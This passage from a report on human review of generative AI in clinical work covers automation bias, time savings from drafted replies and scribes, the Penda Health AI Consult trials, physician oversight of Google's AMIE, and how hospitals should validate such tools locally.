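Physicians also likely miss errors because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their simulation may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts they saw were fine. But 22% of those drafts had a significant error, which is probably a far higher rate than in practice, so clinicians' vigilance could fall further there.

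Correct outputs also build trust. A doctor whose AI scribe has been right all morning will read the afternoon's notes faster, which is usually sensible. If 95% of drafts are fine, approving everything is the right decision 95% of the time. But it lets through the errors in the other 5%, and she can't tell in advance which drafts those are. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build this kind of trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show how much they affected the results.

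A draft can also narrow the reader's thinking. Medical Economics lists confirmation bias and functional fixedness, a failure to see alternatives once an answer seems plausible, among the possible explanations for the missed errors. A reader given a paragraph about stomach viruses may only judge whether the paragraph is good, instead of asking what could make the child vomit, as they would have to without a draft.

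Heavy workloads make this worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may be so overextended that they eagerly adopt any technology that promises relief, despite the risks. People also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Clinicians may therefore rely on a tool most when its mistakes are hardest to find.

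### How much do clinicians say they check?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital, conducted between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, and nearly 90% of those 56 used ChatGPT. The most common tasks were referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries. Colleagues who did not see the patient in hospital often act on these documents.

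The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds of these users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected.

Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among the others. The survey measured trust and checking at the same time, so it can't establish which affects the other. Trust may lead people to check less until they encounter a serious error. It's also possible that people who rarely check trust the tool because they rarely find errors.

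The 70% may overstate how much gets checked, because clinicians know they are supposed to check. Some who read every line may also never have opened the record. Stoiacovici and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation, that experienced users may concentrate on the documents most likely to contain errors and skim the rest.

If 5% of drafts were faulty, the faults were spread evenly, and clinicians caught every fault in the 70% of drafts they checked, 1.5% of all drafts would still enter the record with an undetected fault. Of the regular users, 73% were concerned about factual errors, so concern alone doesn't ensure that every draft is checked.

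### Do drafted replies save time?

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used the electronic record's audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff started from the AI's draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Improved prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. The system generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more text to look at for no benefit.

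The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a difference of about 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff decided when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages, so the draft may not explain the whole difference.

Staff used about 19 of every 100 drafts they saw and saved 24 seconds on each, or nearly eight minutes in all. By a rough calculation, they lost time overall if they spent more than about six seconds on each of the other 81. NYU Tandon also reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

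Other pilots found no time savings. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians who received drafts, some immediately and some after a delay, with 70 others. In the Netherlands, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks.

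| Pilot | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 19.4% | 24 seconds less per reply when staff used the draft |
| Garcia and colleagues | 20% | No change in time spent reading, writing or replying |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | no figure | More time reading, no change in reply time |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 58% | Faster drafting, but longer reading cancelled the gain |

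The Dutch clinicians used drafts far more often than the Americans did, but they kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording in only 43% of the replies that began with one. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians sent 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Answering messages takes effort as well as time. At Stanford, clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly even though they did not save measurable time. Guo and colleagues also found that many clinicians felt less burdened in pilots where objective time savings were inconsistent. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, which would be a real benefit. But the work may also feel easier because clinicians are thinking less about the answer.

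### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

Dartmouth's July 2026 release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. It said physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than writing their own. However, the study did not time any clinicians, and the release lists measuring editing time as future work.

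*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. For each message, a fine-tuned LLM compared the draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much text the clinician would have to add and delete.

The best models reduced the estimated editing by 25% to 26% compared with writing from scratch. Drafts from one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of each draft matched the clinician's reply. On this measure, a clinician would delete four-fifths of the draft and still have to write more than half of the reply.

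Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another cut the estimated editing by only 24%. Those replies came from experts, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a draft is wrong. Clinicians disagree about what to include, and in practice a doctor may send an acceptable draft that differs from what she would have written. The measure therefore probably overstates how much editing doctors would do.

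In the analysis, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of replies for the clinicians. In one case in Dartmouth's release, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician replaced that with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

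A reviewer can catch that fault only by noticing that a question is missing from a reply that looks complete. In the simulation, the reply about stomach viruses had a similar problem, and most of the physicians sent it.

### When does checking cancel the saving?

An invented example shows how much the time saved depends on the kind of checking. Suppose a clinician takes 180 seconds to write a reply without AI. With an AI draft, she spends 50 seconds reading it, and 30% of drafts need another 150 seconds of work. She then averages 50 + 0.3 × 150 = 95 seconds per message, which saves her 85 seconds.

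Suppose she also spends 90 seconds checking each draft against the patient's record. Her average rises to 185 seconds, and she loses 5 seconds per message. With these numbers, the tool saves time only if the check takes less than 85 seconds.

Some of the checking may not be extra work. A clinician who writes her own reply often opens the record too, so the 180 seconds may already include some of that time. A draft can save her time by letting her skip the record, but skipping it also lets errors through.

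The example assumes that she uses every draft. If she read each one for 50 seconds and then discarded 80% of them, roughly the share that went unused in New York and at Stanford, she would average 50 + 0.8 × 180 = 194 seconds, even if the others needed no changes. In practice she can probably dismiss a useless draft in a few seconds, which may be why the pilots found little change instead of a large loss of time.

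A check can be worth the time it takes. Over 1,000 messages, the 90-second check takes 25 hours. Suppose 50 of the drafts are faulty and the check raises the share the clinician catches from 30% to 80%, which is a guess. She would then stop 25 more faulty replies, one for every hour of checking. An hour is well worth spending to catch a missed case of ketoacidosis, but it is a long time to spend correcting a typo, so it makes sense to check messages about new symptoms for longer than messages about appointments.

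The same problem complicates trials of scribes, including randomised ones. A doctor who spends less time on her notes may be typing less, checking less or both, and a trial that measures only time can't distinguish between these. It would also need to count the errors left in the signed notes, because on time alone a clinic where doctors sign without reading would appear to benefit most from the tool.

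Clinicians' own estimates of time saved are also hard to interpret. The regular users in the Romanian survey believed AI saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Yet they spent more time on documentation than the other respondents, about 128 minutes a day compared with 115. They may have adopted the tools because they had more to write. After adjusting for such factors, Stoiacovici and colleagues found no clear difference in how burdensome the two groups considered their documentation, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

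### Does a clinician with AI still do better than a clinician alone?

The case against relying on review is that quick reading misses errors, as the messaging simulation shows, while thorough verification can use up the time savings that justified buying the tool. A clinic that has already filled the saved time with extra appointments can't easily ask its doctors to verify more. Expertise and training offer limited help, since even the very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and physicians trained in AI did worse when given altered advice. On this view, a policy that names the clinician as the safeguard mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

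Defenders of these tools can accept most of that and still recommend them, because unaided clinicians make mistakes too. The total number of errors is what matters to patients, and a tool can reduce it even if reviewers miss most of the tool's own mistakes. If 3.5% of replies sent with AI help are faulty, patients are better off with the tool if physicians working alone would get 6% wrong, but worse off if they would get only 2% wrong. The messaging simulation had no group working without drafts, so it can't show whether the drafts increased or reduced total errors.

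Some direct comparisons favour combining clinicians and AI. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 13 retina specialists assessed answers to 21 questions of the kind patients ask. Answers that an expert produced with GPT-4 scored higher for quality than those written by experts alone or by AI alone, and the experts reported taking less time. The evidence is much stronger in imaging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%.

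The evidence on diagnosis with LLMs is less favourable. Sánchez reports a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians often failed to benefit from access to the model, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions, though the trial didn't test why. If they did reject good advice, reviewers can err by rejecting correct output as well as by accepting wrong output, and telling doctors to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse.

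A later randomised trial, which *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises, found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 for patient care tasks. The same paper cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have AI training or work more collaboratively with the model. Models newer than GPT-4 should give wrong advice less often, but that doesn't mean doctors have become better at recognising it.

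Sánchez suggests an explanation for the difference between imaging and diagnosis. A radiologist can check a spot that an AI marks on a mammogram with little effort, by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis proposed by an LLM takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the evidence on drafted replies, where finding the missing question requires thinking through the patient's problem.

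Both positions can therefore be right about the same tool. Clinics shouldn't assume that review catches most errors, and the simulation is a reason to plan for a catch rate nearer a third. But a low catch rate alone doesn't show that the tool does harm. Whether it does depends on how often the same clinicians would be wrong without it, which few studies of drafted text have measured.

Clinicians' unaided performance may also change over time. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured loss of skill after routine AI use, and it examined AI that detects growths in colonoscopy images, not generative AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences in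 patients or time of year could explain some of the fall, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. If something similar happens to doctors who stop writing their own notes and replies, they may gradually get worse at noticing what a draft leaves out.

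## How can work and screens be arranged so that checking is possible?

To check a draft, a clinician needs easy access to its source and enough time to use it. Screens and work routines can provide both, and can make the clinician stop where an error would do the most harm. The best evidence comes from clinics in Kenya, where an LLM that checks clinicians' work led to better notes and treatment plans, though a later trial didn't show that patients recovered more often. Researchers have tried some other measures on a small scale and proposed others without testing them.

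### Putting the source beside the draft

The most direct measure is to link each sentence of a draft to its source, such as a passage in the transcript or an entry in the record, so that the reader can click on the sentence and see what supports it. This is meant to help the reader catch fabrications and distorted facts. In the invented visit described earlier, a link from the normal heart examination would lead nowhere, or to a passage about something else, and the doctor could see within seconds that the software had made up the examination.

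Links can also mislead. The software may link a claim to a passage on the right subject that doesn't support it, and a reader may take the link as proof without opening it. If the speech software wrongly transcribed "did faint", the link leads to the same mistake. Opening every link is also slow. The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined had about 29 sentences each, so at five seconds per sentence a doctor would need almost two and a half minutes per note, or 48 minutes for 20 notes. Links are therefore better for checking a few important statements than for checking everything.

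In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version that pairs each section of text with its supporting data. Their tool drafts reports for patients with conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, using medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue. The physician reviews the report on a single page, with charts beside the sentences they support. If the draft describes a rise in blood pressure, she can check it against the curve next to it. She edits the text in place, ticks a box to confirm the medicines, chooses a follow-up interval and approves the report. The model can't approve or send anything.

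Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They found one minor problem and nothing critical to safety. They also rated the tool from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as writing the report by hand. It scored 5.08 for ease of finding information and 4.79 for time saved. The 5.08 is barely above the score for no change, though Zhang and colleagues call it strong.

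They explain the lack of time savings by an "accountability paradox", in which physicians who are responsible for the whole report feel they must check all of it, however good the draft is. That is plausible, but the study relied on the physicians' impressions of how long the work took instead of measuring it. It also included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the charts helped anyone catch a mistake.

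### Gaps, doubts and omissions

The same tool marks missing data instead of guessing. This is meant to prevent fabrication, because LLMs often fill gaps with something plausible, as the scribes did when they made up patients' names. It also keeps the reader from assuming that a measurement nobody took was normal. The physicians scored the tool's handling of missing data at 4.75, slightly below their usual practice. Software can mark a gap only where an entry is expected, such as a blood-pressure reading, so it can't flag a drug that the patient forgot to mention.

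A fixed template specifies what the software should write and what the reader should look for. Zhang and colleagues use the same three parts for every topic: what happened, why it matters and what to do next. A visit note could have fixed headings for allergies, current medicines and examination. An empty heading makes an omission easy to see, and a reader who always finds the medicines in the same place can check them faster.

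A template can also encourage fabrication if the software treats every heading as a space to fill. That may be why some scribes wrote examination sections for telephone calls. "Not examined" and "not discussed" therefore have to be acceptable entries. Templates cover only what their designers foresaw. A heading for current medicines may not prompt anyone to record that the patient stopped taking a tablet two weeks ago.

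An uncertainty display highlights the parts of a draft in which the model has the least confidence, such as words to which it gave a low probability. It is aimed at misheard drug names and doubtful numbers, and lets the reader concentrate on a few words. But those probabilities partly reflect wording. A model may give "dizzy" a low probability because "light-headed" would also be correct, and give a normal heart examination a high probability because so many notes contain one. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu propose training physicians to treat these signals as a guide to reliability, not as a substitute for the truth.

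Highlighting uncertain text can't reveal an omission, because there is no text to highlight. If the draft leaves out the stopped tablet and goes straight from the patient's dizziness to her blood pressure, it may contain no low-confidence words. Highlights elsewhere could even make the omission harder to notice, just as readers in the breast-screening study missed more of the cancers that the AI hadn't marked.

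To find an omission, someone has to start from the source and check whether each item appears in the draft. The screen could list the medicines, symptoms and plans in the transcript and mark those that the draft doesn't mention. Software can prepare this list, but it may miss a fact that is also missing from the draft.

A fixed rule can also catch some omissions without relying on the model's uncertainty. The chronic-disease tool labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. If a patient with hypertension has missed the daily blood-pressure checks, a rule labels the case urgent regardless of the other indicators.

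### Steps that make the clinician stop and think

A screen can require the clinician to confirm medicines, allergies and doses separately before signing. These details accounted for the largest group of failures in Fox and colleagues' audit, and mistakes in them can quickly harm a patient. The medicines checkbox in the chronic-disease tool is a simple example, but the pilot didn't measure its effect.

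Clinicians who confirm a whole medicines list by ticking one box soon do it out of habit, and a list of only the draft's medicines can't show them what the draft left out. A better screen would show the draft's medicines beside those in the record and prompt the clinician to check each difference. This comparison would miss an error that appears in both lists, so it is also useful to check with the patient.

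The clinician can also record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. This is meant to reduce automation bias, because she has to think about the case without a suggestion and can then see where the two disagree. It works less well if she types a vague phrase just to reach the AI's answer, or abandons a correct judgment when the AI disagrees. With an AI scribe, writing a full note first would duplicate the scribe's work, but one line with the diagnosis and plan takes a few seconds.

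Requiring clinicians to give reasons is meant to discourage them from accepting AI output out of habit. Pan and colleagues propose that, for higher-risk decisions, clinicians attest to their reasoning in text fields that call for clinical details. If a field is poorly designed, a clinician could simply enter "Reviewed and agree", which would not show whether they had checked the output. If clinicians have to justify rejecting the AI's advice but can accept it with one click, the form makes automation bias worse.

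### An AI that checks the clinician

With AI Consult, the clinician writes the record and an LLM reviews it, which reverses the usual roles and puts the clinician's judgment first. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool for its clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients themselves after three years of academic training and a supervised internship.

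An early version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, often ignored correct advice and accepted some bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when this version was in use. The LLM gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 encounters, the clinicians' original notes contained risks that were gone from the final version.

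An internal audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice from the same version. At the rate found in the later review, it should have found about eight. The two sets of reviewers may have judged unsafe advice by different standards, which is a reason to be cautious about a clinic's audit of its own tool.

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. When the clinician moves on from a key field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

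WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how an alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, act on information she already had. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because the heart rate in his record was high. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it.

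Penda found that timing was critical. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Responses were also too slow in live use until engineers cut the average time to less than three seconds.

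### Did the alerts improve care?

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in 15 clinics to use AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated a random sample of the records. In visits after an introductory month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Based on the published figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so most remained. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

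At first, the alerts alone seemed to do little. The software also ran in silent mode for the comparison group, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. The rate was initially 35% to 40% in both. Penda then showed clinicians their own rates and their rank among colleagues, and had experienced users coach them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the introductory month to 13% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during that first month, so the coaching may not explain all the improvement.

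The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues with 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted estimate; the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

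The trial did find better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, treatment plan and note when the clinician had AI Consult (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). This result is consistent with the earlier study, but it doesn't show whether better notes lead to better health.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the LLM's recommendations as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. A window that clinicians must acknowledge can make sure they see a warning, but they may still not act on it appropriately.

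### Friction and alert fatigue

A forced step slows a clinician down, which gives her a chance to notice an error. But if most of these steps are pointless, she learns to click through them even when one is important, a problem known as alert fatigue. AI Consult produced 155,450 responses in 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit. If each had opened a window, clinicians would probably have stopped reading them.

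Even with the colours, the software's first response was still red in at least one category in 35% of visits in the AI group at the end of the study by Korom and colleagues. In early tests, the software gave red alerts for details of a patient's history that clinicians at Penda didn't usually record, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also fixed a fault that made the software check an unfinished field when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which sometimes led to a string of irrelevant warnings.

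When interruptions are less frequent, more errors pass without triggering one. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the proportion of visits with an error.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

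For diagnosis and treatment, a worse colour meant a higher risk of error. But the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a clinician who treats green as approval will miss many errors. For tests, the colours didn't indicate whether a decision was good or bad.

### Matching the review to the risk

A clinic can limit how much checking slows work by reserving closer review for tasks where an error would be worse. Pan and colleagues propose grading each task by the severity of possible harm, how urgent and reversible the resulting action is, how uncertain or disputed the output is, and whether bias could affect the decision. Low-risk tasks would get a brief check. Higher-risk tasks would require independent reasoning and a written attestation, and the highest-risk tasks would also go to a second reviewer. The level of review would rise if, for example,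 the patient was unstable or the data were incomplete.

The framework puts note drafting in a low tier because a clinician can easily verify the text. That seems too broad, because one note can contain both trivial and dangerous errors. The level of review should depend on the statement as well as the kind of document.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a potentially serious error, close to the rate that Taylor and colleagues found. If the clinic forced a check on every note, 950 of those checks would be unnecessary. Now suppose it forces a check only on the 300 notes that change a medicine or describe a new symptom, and that 30 of the 50 notes with errors are among them. One forced check in ten would then involve a real error, instead of one in 20, and clinicians would have 700 fewer interruptions. But the other 20 notes with errors would get only a brief check.

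The clinic would have to audit some of the low-risk notes to find out whether it had set the threshold for low risk correctly. Pan and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass the checks and how burdensome clinicians find the checks. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them with clinicians.

### A physician who reviews afterwards

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted it so that a physician makes the medical decisions later. The AI takes the patient's history but gives no diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second model screens each reply to enforce this. The AI then drafts a note and a message to the patient. The note always has four parts: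 what the patient reported, objective findings, assessment and plan.

The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. She can check a statement against the conversation, edit the note or message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The design was based on interviews with ten physicians, who wanted access to the original transcript and the ability to edit each section.

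The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios in which actors played patients. Physicians with supervisory experience reviewed work by the AI and by less experienced physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who had done each interview. The reviewers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

The transcript appears to have helped the supervisors correct fabrications, which a qualitative review found they did consistently. But independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits made the AI's diagnostic assessment better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that supervisors and judges may have had different uses for the notes in mind, such as billing or communicating with the patient. Another possible reason is that checking a fact against a transcript is easier than improving a diagnosis.

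A transcript also won't include the answer to a question that nobody asked. On average, the AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each scenario. Both human groups covered fewer, and a good clinician wouldn't always ask about every sign. But the supervisor still has to notice when a missing answer matters and ask for another consultation.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients who had urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice. AMIE took histories and presented possible diagnoses to the patients. Its lists of diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of primary care physicians. It worked only through text chat, without the electronic record, so it had no list of medicines to compare with what patients said. This was an initial feasibility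 study, and its conclusions are more about the AI's consultations than about whether a physician's later review would catch errors.

### Time for review, and a second reader

Protected review time is time that the clinic reserves for checking and doesn't fill with appointments. It is meant to help clinicians catch errors they would miss when rushed. The AMIE study gives some idea of how much time this could require. Supervisors' reviews took about 60% as long as physicians in an earlier study had taken to conduct a whole consultation by text. The supervisors also found reviewing and editing the notes demanding.

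The evidence from Penda on visit length is mixed. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was greater when the tool responded more often. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Perhaps clinicians in the trial spent less time on the alerts because nobody was pressing them to respond, but neither study tested that. Neither study set aside time for review, so they can't show how much this would help.

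A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the first reviewer catches 15. If a second reviewer independently caught 30% of the other 35, that would stop about ten more, and about 25 would still go out. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because two people reading the same fluent text may miss the same errors, and each may rely on the other to be careful.

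A second reviewer adds more if they have different knowledge from the first. A pharmacist may notice that a dose is wrong for the patient's kidney function, even if the doctor saw no problem and the transcript shows none. Pan and colleagues suggest involving pharmacists in some medication checks and reserving second reviews for high-risk or disputed cases. Patients can also check whether the note correctly records what they said and which tablets they take. AHRQ describes patients who review AI-assisted content as an additional "human in the loop". Patients can't be the main safeguard, because many won't read the note or know which clinical details are wrong.

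### A redesigned visit note

This example returns to the 70-year-old woman with dizziness. The clinic, its software and the times are invented. The ambient scribe keeps the transcript for 30 days.

1. At the start of the visit, the doctor checks the patient's name and date of birth with her against the open record. The software loads the record's lists of medicines and allergies.

2. During the examination, the doctor reads both blood-pressure measurements aloud from the monitor. They are now in the transcript, so the scribe can include them and the doctor can check them later.

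3. Before the draft appears, the doctor types one line with her own assessment and plan, based on the patient's account and the examination. She can compare this with the draft and look into any disagreement.

4. The draft appears under fixed headings, with links to the transcript or record and "not recorded" where there is no information. The scribe has invented a normal heart examination. The software finds no supporting passage and marks the statement, and the doctor deletes it because she didn't examine the heart.

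5. While the patient is still in the room, the doctor goes through the medicines, doses and allergies with her. The screen shows the record's list beside the draft. When the doctor asks about each tablet, the patient says she stopped one of them two weeks ago. The doctor corrects the note and the medication list, and reconsiders the plan before explaining it.

6. After the patient leaves, the doctor has a reserved minute for the statements that matter most. She follows the links to check "did not faint", the blood-pressure readings and the follow-up plan against the transcript. She also looks at a list of facts from the transcript that are missing from the note. She reads the rest for plausibility.

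7. If the plan involves a high-risk medicine, the doctor writes a specific reason for accepting it. A pharmacist then checks the medicine and dose against the record and recent blood tests before the patient receives it. Other notes skip this step.

8. The doctor signs the note, and the patient can read it through the portal that evening. If she reports an error, a nurse compares the note with the transcript and sends any correction to the doctor for approval.

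The next table separates the measures that clinicians used in the three systems from those that were not tested in any of them. Each measure they used was part of a larger package, so the studies don't show how much it contributed.

| Measure | Evidence from the three systems |
|---|---|
| Clinician's own entry before the AI's response (step 3) | Part of AI Consult, including the randomised trial; nobody tested the order separately |
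| Transcript beside a note with fixed headings (steps 4 and 6) | Physicians used it in the study by Vedadi and colleagues, with actors as patients |
| Marked gaps and confirmation of medicines (steps 4 and 5) | Three physicians used simple versions in the pilot by Zhang and colleagues |
| Links from each sentence and a list of missing facts (steps 4 and 6) | Not tested |
| Reserved review time (step 6) | Not tested |
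| Written reason and pharmacist's review (step 7) | Not tested; Pan and colleagues propose similar measures |
| Patient's review of the note (step 8) | Not tested; AHRQ recommends it |

If the doctor spends 10 seconds on her own assessment, 50 seconds on the medicines and one minute on the final check, the routine takes two minutes per visit, or 40 minutes for 20 visits. She might have spent some of that time on the medicines anyway. Before adding appointments, the clinic should subtract the rest from any time the scribe saves.

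## What should a hospital test before a tool goes live, and how often should it test again?

Before a tool goes live, a hospital should test it on local cases, first in silent mode and then with a few clinicians using it. After launch, the hospital should repeat a smaller test on a schedule and after every change. A test of a hundred notes will reveal common faults, but it is too small to show that serious errors are rare, even if it finds no errors.

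### Why a supplier's results may not carry over

A supplier's error rate reflects the patients, languages and software in its own test. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, describes a comparison of a commercial scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The commercial scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children, so a children's hospital would learn little from the adult result.

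Even a hospital that builds its own tool can leave gaps in its testing. Singapore General Hospital's scribe supports five languages, but *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* covered only consultations in English, Mandarin and Malay, so it provides no evidence about notes from visits in the other two, Tamil and Cantonese.

The details that a tool must preserve vary by specialty. A cardiologist needs exact doses, and a psychiatrist may need the patient's own words. A local template can add a heading that the software fills with an invented finding. The same summary tool can also reproduce two hospitals' records faithfully but mislead doctors at only one of them, because that hospital's medication list still includes tablets that patients stopped taking years ago.

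Published studies don't fill these gaps. *Validating Digital Scribes*, another scoping review, found that evaluation methods varied widely and that most studies used simulated or retrospective data. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google employees.

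### Defining the use and the unacceptable errors

Local validation starts with a written description of how the tool will be used. The description needs to be specific enough to test, such as "draft notes for adult outpatient visits in English, which the doctor reviews before signing" rather than "documentation support". It also makes clear which uses the test doesn't cover. If doctors start asking the AI scribe for possible diagnoses, as some UK GPs do, that is a new use and needs its own test.

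Next, clinicians list the errors they won't accept. For an AI scribe, these might be a wrong drug, dose or allergy, an invented examination, a lost negative such as "did faint" for "did not faint", and a missing diagnosis or urgent plan. For drafted replies, the list should include a missed warning sign.

A general quality score is a poor substitute for this list. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes had their largest advantages in organisation and thoroughness, but scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Still, a hospital that looked only at the total could approve a tool that writes better-organised notes but makes more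 mistakes.

### Choosing the cases

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 5% of visits involve an interpreter, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. A stratified sample avoids this by grouping local cases by characteristics such as specialty, language, age and visit type (telephone or in person), then drawing randomly from each group.

The hospital then needs to weight each group's error rate by its share of visits to get an overall rate. Suppose reviewers find serious errors in 3 of 150 notes from English visits (2%) and 9 of 150 from Spanish visits (6%). The sample's error rate is 4%, but if 90% of the clinic's visits are in English and 10% are in Spanish, the clinic's rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%.

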